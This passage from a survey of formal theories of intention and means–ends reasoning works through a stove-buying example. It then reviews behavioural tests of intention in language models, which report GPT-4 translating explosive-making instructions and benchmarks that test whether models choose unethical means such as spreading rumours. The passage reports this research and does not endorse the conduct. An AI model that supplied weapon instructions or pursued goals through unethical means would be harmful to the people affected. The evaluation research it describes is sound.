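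Souza's team also require the agent to want everything that an adopted plan lists as a result. If "light the stove" lists smoke, an agent whose most desirable worlds are free of smoke can't adopt the plan. A programmer could leave smoke off the list, but then the agent couldn't foresee it.

### Logics of means and ends

The logic of Hughes and colleagues, described earlier, defines necessary and sufficient means but doesn't include an agent's intentions. By its definition, lighting the stove is a sufficient means to both a warm hut and smoke. We can call the smoke a side effect only if we add that the owner's end is warmth.

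van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022), in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments*, develop von Wright's ideas about what makes something a good instrument. They want to explain how an agent comes to think that one means is better than another. Their agent collects past cases in which it tried each action, generalises from how often the action served the purpose, and then applies the result to the present case, allowing for chance and interference. For example, if stoves kept the owner warm on nine cold nights out of ten and electric heaters on six out of ten, she has some reason to judge stoves the better instrument.

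This is a useful addition, since most of the other models take such judgements as given. It also allows new experience to overturn them. But the owner has never had a stove before, and van Berkel and colleagues leave advice, hearsay and theoretical knowledge for future work, so the owner would have nothing to generalise from. They also leave out sequences of actions, so the model can't represent ordering, fitting and lighting the stove as successive steps.

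Both logics evaluate an action under a description such as "buy the 5 kW stove". Neither captures the problem at the shop, which is that the owner has no way to match that description to a crate.

### Intention as the reason for an action

A BDI program's intentions are easy to find because the program stores them. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that agents produced by machine learning have no such explicit record. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, therefore define intention through causes and preferences. Roughly, an agent intends its action to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

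In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still have a reason if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, because he would still want the money. So he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

For the hut, suppose that the stove is certain to work, that a warm hut is worth £2,000 to the owner, and that she would pay £50 to be rid of the smoke:

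| What she does | What would happen anyway | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Buys, fits and lights the stove | Nothing relevant | £2,000 − £450 − £50 = £1,500 |
| Nothing | The hut is warm | £2,000 |
| Nothing | There is smoke | −£50 |
| Lights a stove without buying or fitting one | Someone has fitted a stove | £2,000 − £50 = £1,950 |

If the hut were going to be warm anyway, doing nothing would be better than buying the stove, so she intends to warm it. Guaranteed smoke would not make doing nothing better, so she doesn't intend the smoke. She does intend to have a stove fitted, because if one were already fitted she could skip that step. The definition separates the means from the side effect, which was difficult in the intention logics.

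The full definition allows for several outcomes at once. With Y for a set of outcomes, *a* for the chosen action and *b* for an alternative, the condition is:

Expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of *b* with Y fixed as *a* would have left it.

Y must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set meets the condition. Without this requirement, the owner would count as intending smoke. If warmth and smoke were both guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth £1,950, which is more than £1,500, so the two together meet the condition. But warmth meets it alone, so the minimal set excludes smoke.

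Some people need more than one outcome to make an action worthwhile. Suppose another owner likes the smell of smoke and values it at £100. The stove is worth £1,650 to him, and insulation with a heater is worth £1,440. The insulation option would be worth £1,540 if it came with the smoke, and £1,550 if it came at the stove's price. It would match the stove's £1,650 only if it had both. So he chose the stove over insulation for both its price and its smoke.

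What the definition counts as intended depends on which alternatives we consider. If we compare the first owner's stove only with insulation, guaranteeing warmth makes no difference, because insulation also warms the hut. The definition then implies that she intends to save £110 but not to warm the hut. Ward and colleagues compare an action with a set of reference alternatives and require only one of them to meet the condition, so the definition gives the right answer if the modeller includes "do nothing". *Contrastive Intentions* suggests a different response, because it treats intention as a relation between an agent, an action and an alternative. We could then say that she intends to warm the hut rather than leave it cold, and to save money rather than insulate.

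Intention in this sense also depends on the agent's beliefs. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to kill his uncle and accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and his uncle are two people, so he doesn't intend to kill either of them by running over the pedestrian. Similarly, an agent's policy can depend only on what it observes, so until she has looked, the shop owner can't follow a policy of taking whichever crate holds the larger stove.

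The definition is weaker on the other tests. Its outcomes must have definite values from the start, which excludes vague ends. It concerns the intention *with which* an agent acts, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from intentions for the future, so it doesn't cover an owner who has yet to choose a means. It implies that she should reconsider an action if she would get the intended outcome without it, but it includes no rule for when to reopen a plan.

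### Testing language models

We usually can't inspect a machine's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which tests whether the system changes what it does when we guarantee an outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always acts optimally, however we change the situation, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

They first applied this to two agents that earlier researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The other agent, trained with coins in varied places, did change course.

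They then tried GPT-4. When a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, the model told him to call for help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. In another test, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It gave hints, kept hinting if he said "apple", and stopped once he said "banana".

GPT-4 gave a less welcome result when asked to translate French instructions for making an explosive. It translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. On a simple reading of the definition, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the explosive, or that the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence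 was meant to guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive, but it also changed something else. The same could happen in any test that works by rewording a prompt.

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, turned the method into multiple-choice benchmarks. A model counted as intending to help if it chose a helpful answer and then, on learning that the user had already followed it, chose a different helpful answer. Larger models scored higher, and the best were close to perfect. Other questions tested whether models would use unethical means, such as spreading rumours about a superior to get the superior's job. No model consistently chose the unethical option when the goal required it and dropped it otherwise.

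This second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because two small Llama models usually chose the unethical option in *both* cases. They counted as not intending it because they failed to adapt, but a person who spread rumours for no reason would not seem much better than one who had a reason. The test also measures whether a model understands that circumstances have changed, which may partly explain why small models scored badly on helpfulness. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the team acknowledge that this makes GPT-4's own results somewhat circular.

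*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the definition to an algorithm's design instead of its behaviour, by asking whether the algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause an outcome. This test seems to reveal the designer's intentions more than the algorithm's.

A more recent experiment directly tests whether an agent treats an object as a means to its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way around small grids described in text. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. So it mostly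 treated the key as a means, but was also drawn to it for some other reason. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

### Whether goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and different models may fit equally well.

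Their main example is a mouse that heads for some cheese in a maze. Its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and might also include eating today rather than tomorrow. We can always add another detail to the description of a goal, and they see no general way to tell whether an agent pursues the more detailed goal or the less detailed one. Some behavioural measures also fail when the agent can't affect the result. For example, if there is no cheese in the maze, random wandering does as well as any search.

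They also think looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter, because systems with different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, but their classifiers did no better than chance at identifying each network's task from its raw weights.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes the broader claim that whether something is an agent at all depends on choices such as where we draw its boundary. For instance, if the owner's brother fits the stove, we could treat him as part of her surroundings or treat the two as one agent.

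One reply is that experiments can answer many of the questions about the mouse. We can replace the cheese with other food, or delay the meal, and see what the mouse does. Ward's method does this systematically. Rajcic and Søgaard could respond that there will always be more details to test. That is true, but it is also true of ordinary scientific claims, and each experiment still rules out some descriptions.

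Some of the questions may instead have no answer because the agent's end is indefinite. On 1 November the owner hasn't decided between 15 °C and 16 °C, so there is no fact about which she wants, and an observer who can't tell may not have missed anything. The mouse's end may also be indefinite, rather than just unknown to the observer.

Arghal and colleagues respond to criticism of purely behavioural tests by adding evidence from inside the model. They trained classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The maps were rough but usually placed the model and its goal near the right squares. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58% on average were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal with a mistaken map. Some matches would occur by chance, though, since two of the four possible moves are often good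 in an open grid. Altering the internal activity also didn't reliably change the model's moves, so the researchers leave open whether these maps guide them.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, which narrows the dispute. An observer has to choose which outcomes and alternatives to include, as the comparison of the stove with insulation showed. But once the observer states that choice, whether the owner would still buy the stove if the hut were going to be warm anyway depends on the owner, not the observer.

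The table shows how the main models do on the five tests. "Generic only" means the model can represent a broad end but not one whose meaning is still undecided.

| Model | Vague ends | Side effects | Open means | Identification | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility over complete courses | No | Only by comparing further courses | No | Yes, if the modeller lists the choices correctly | Recalculates, ignoring earlier plans |
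| Policies and options | No | Only by comparing further courses | Only as choices worked out in advance | Yes | Follows the policy or the option's stopping rule |
| Decision theory with costs of thinking | Only as uncertainty about preferences | Only by comparing further courses | Yes, once it stores plans | Yes | Yes, with a rule set by the designer |
| Cohen and Levesque | Generic only | Partly, by what the agent tracks | Yes | Only with Moore's requirement | When the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant |
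| Rao and Georgeff | Generic only | Not without losing means too | Yes | Only with Moore's requirement or a decision tree | By a separate strategy of commitment |
| Logics of means and ends | Generic only | Only once someone states the end | No | No | Only for judgements about means |
| Ward and colleagues | No | Yes, given suitable alternatives | No | Yes | Only if the outcome would happen anyway |
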